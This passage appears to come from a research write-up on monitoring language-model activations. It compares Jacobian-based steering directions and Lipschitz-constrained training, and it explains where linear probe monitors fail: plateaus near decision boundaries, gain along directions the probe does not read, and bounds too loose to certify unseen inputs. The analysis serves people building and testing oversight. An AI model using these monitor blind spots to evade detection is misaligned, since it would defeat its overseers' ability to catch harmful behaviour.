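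The choice of σ determines how much of the nonlinearity the model keeps. With σ(x) = x, the method finds the directions that the average Jacobian amplifies most. With σ(x) = x², it uses second derivatives, and with σ(x) = eˣ − 1, it includes derivatives of every order. The exponential version produced the best steering vectors and the linear version the worst. This suggests the average Jacobian misses useful structure, but the linear version also requires its directions to be perpendicular, which may explain some of the difference.

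Higher derivatives don't solve the plateau problem by themselves. At t = 0.3, every derivative of the two-neuron step is zero, so even infinitely many of them wouldn't reveal the jump at 0.5. Smooth activation functions and averaging over many prompts make such a complete failure unlikely. The method has been tested only for steering, so its accuracy as a monitor is still unknown.

### Limits on sensitivity set during training

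*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* instead limits the model's sensitivity by restricting the size of its weight matrices throughout training. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's parts then gives a known Lipschitz bound L for the whole network, without assuming that the network is nearly linear.

Keeping the bound small greatly reduces performance. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. A version that matched the baseline had a bound of about 10²⁶⁴. Its true sensitivity is presumably far lower, but a bound that large provides no useful guarantee.

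### Averages, local estimates and bounds

An average such as the J-lens gives a monitor a direction without labelled examples of the behaviour, which could be valuable when examples are too rare or dangerous to collect. The direction still has to pass the same tests as any other direction.

An operator can use the gradient g(x) to compute the unread gain ‖g(x)‖ sin θ at the current input and judge how far to trust a score there. A high value is a reason to send the case for closer review, but a low value is less reassuring about the score, because the activation may be on a plateau with a boundary nearby. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass and a differentiable behaviour score. The model will compute that behaviour score itself a moment later if the behaviour is the next token, but there is usually no such score for an action 500 tokens away.

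Only a bound can rule out an unseen failure, but an inner product can't use the bound. To use it, a monitor would have to measure the distance from each new activation to a tested one, which would usually be much too large. With L = 10 and a tested input 2 below the dangerous level, the safe distance is 0.2, but two ordinary activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small are typically about 50 apart. A constrained model may have smaller activations, but the bound would need to be far tighter relative to their spacing before tested inputs could show that many new ones are safe.
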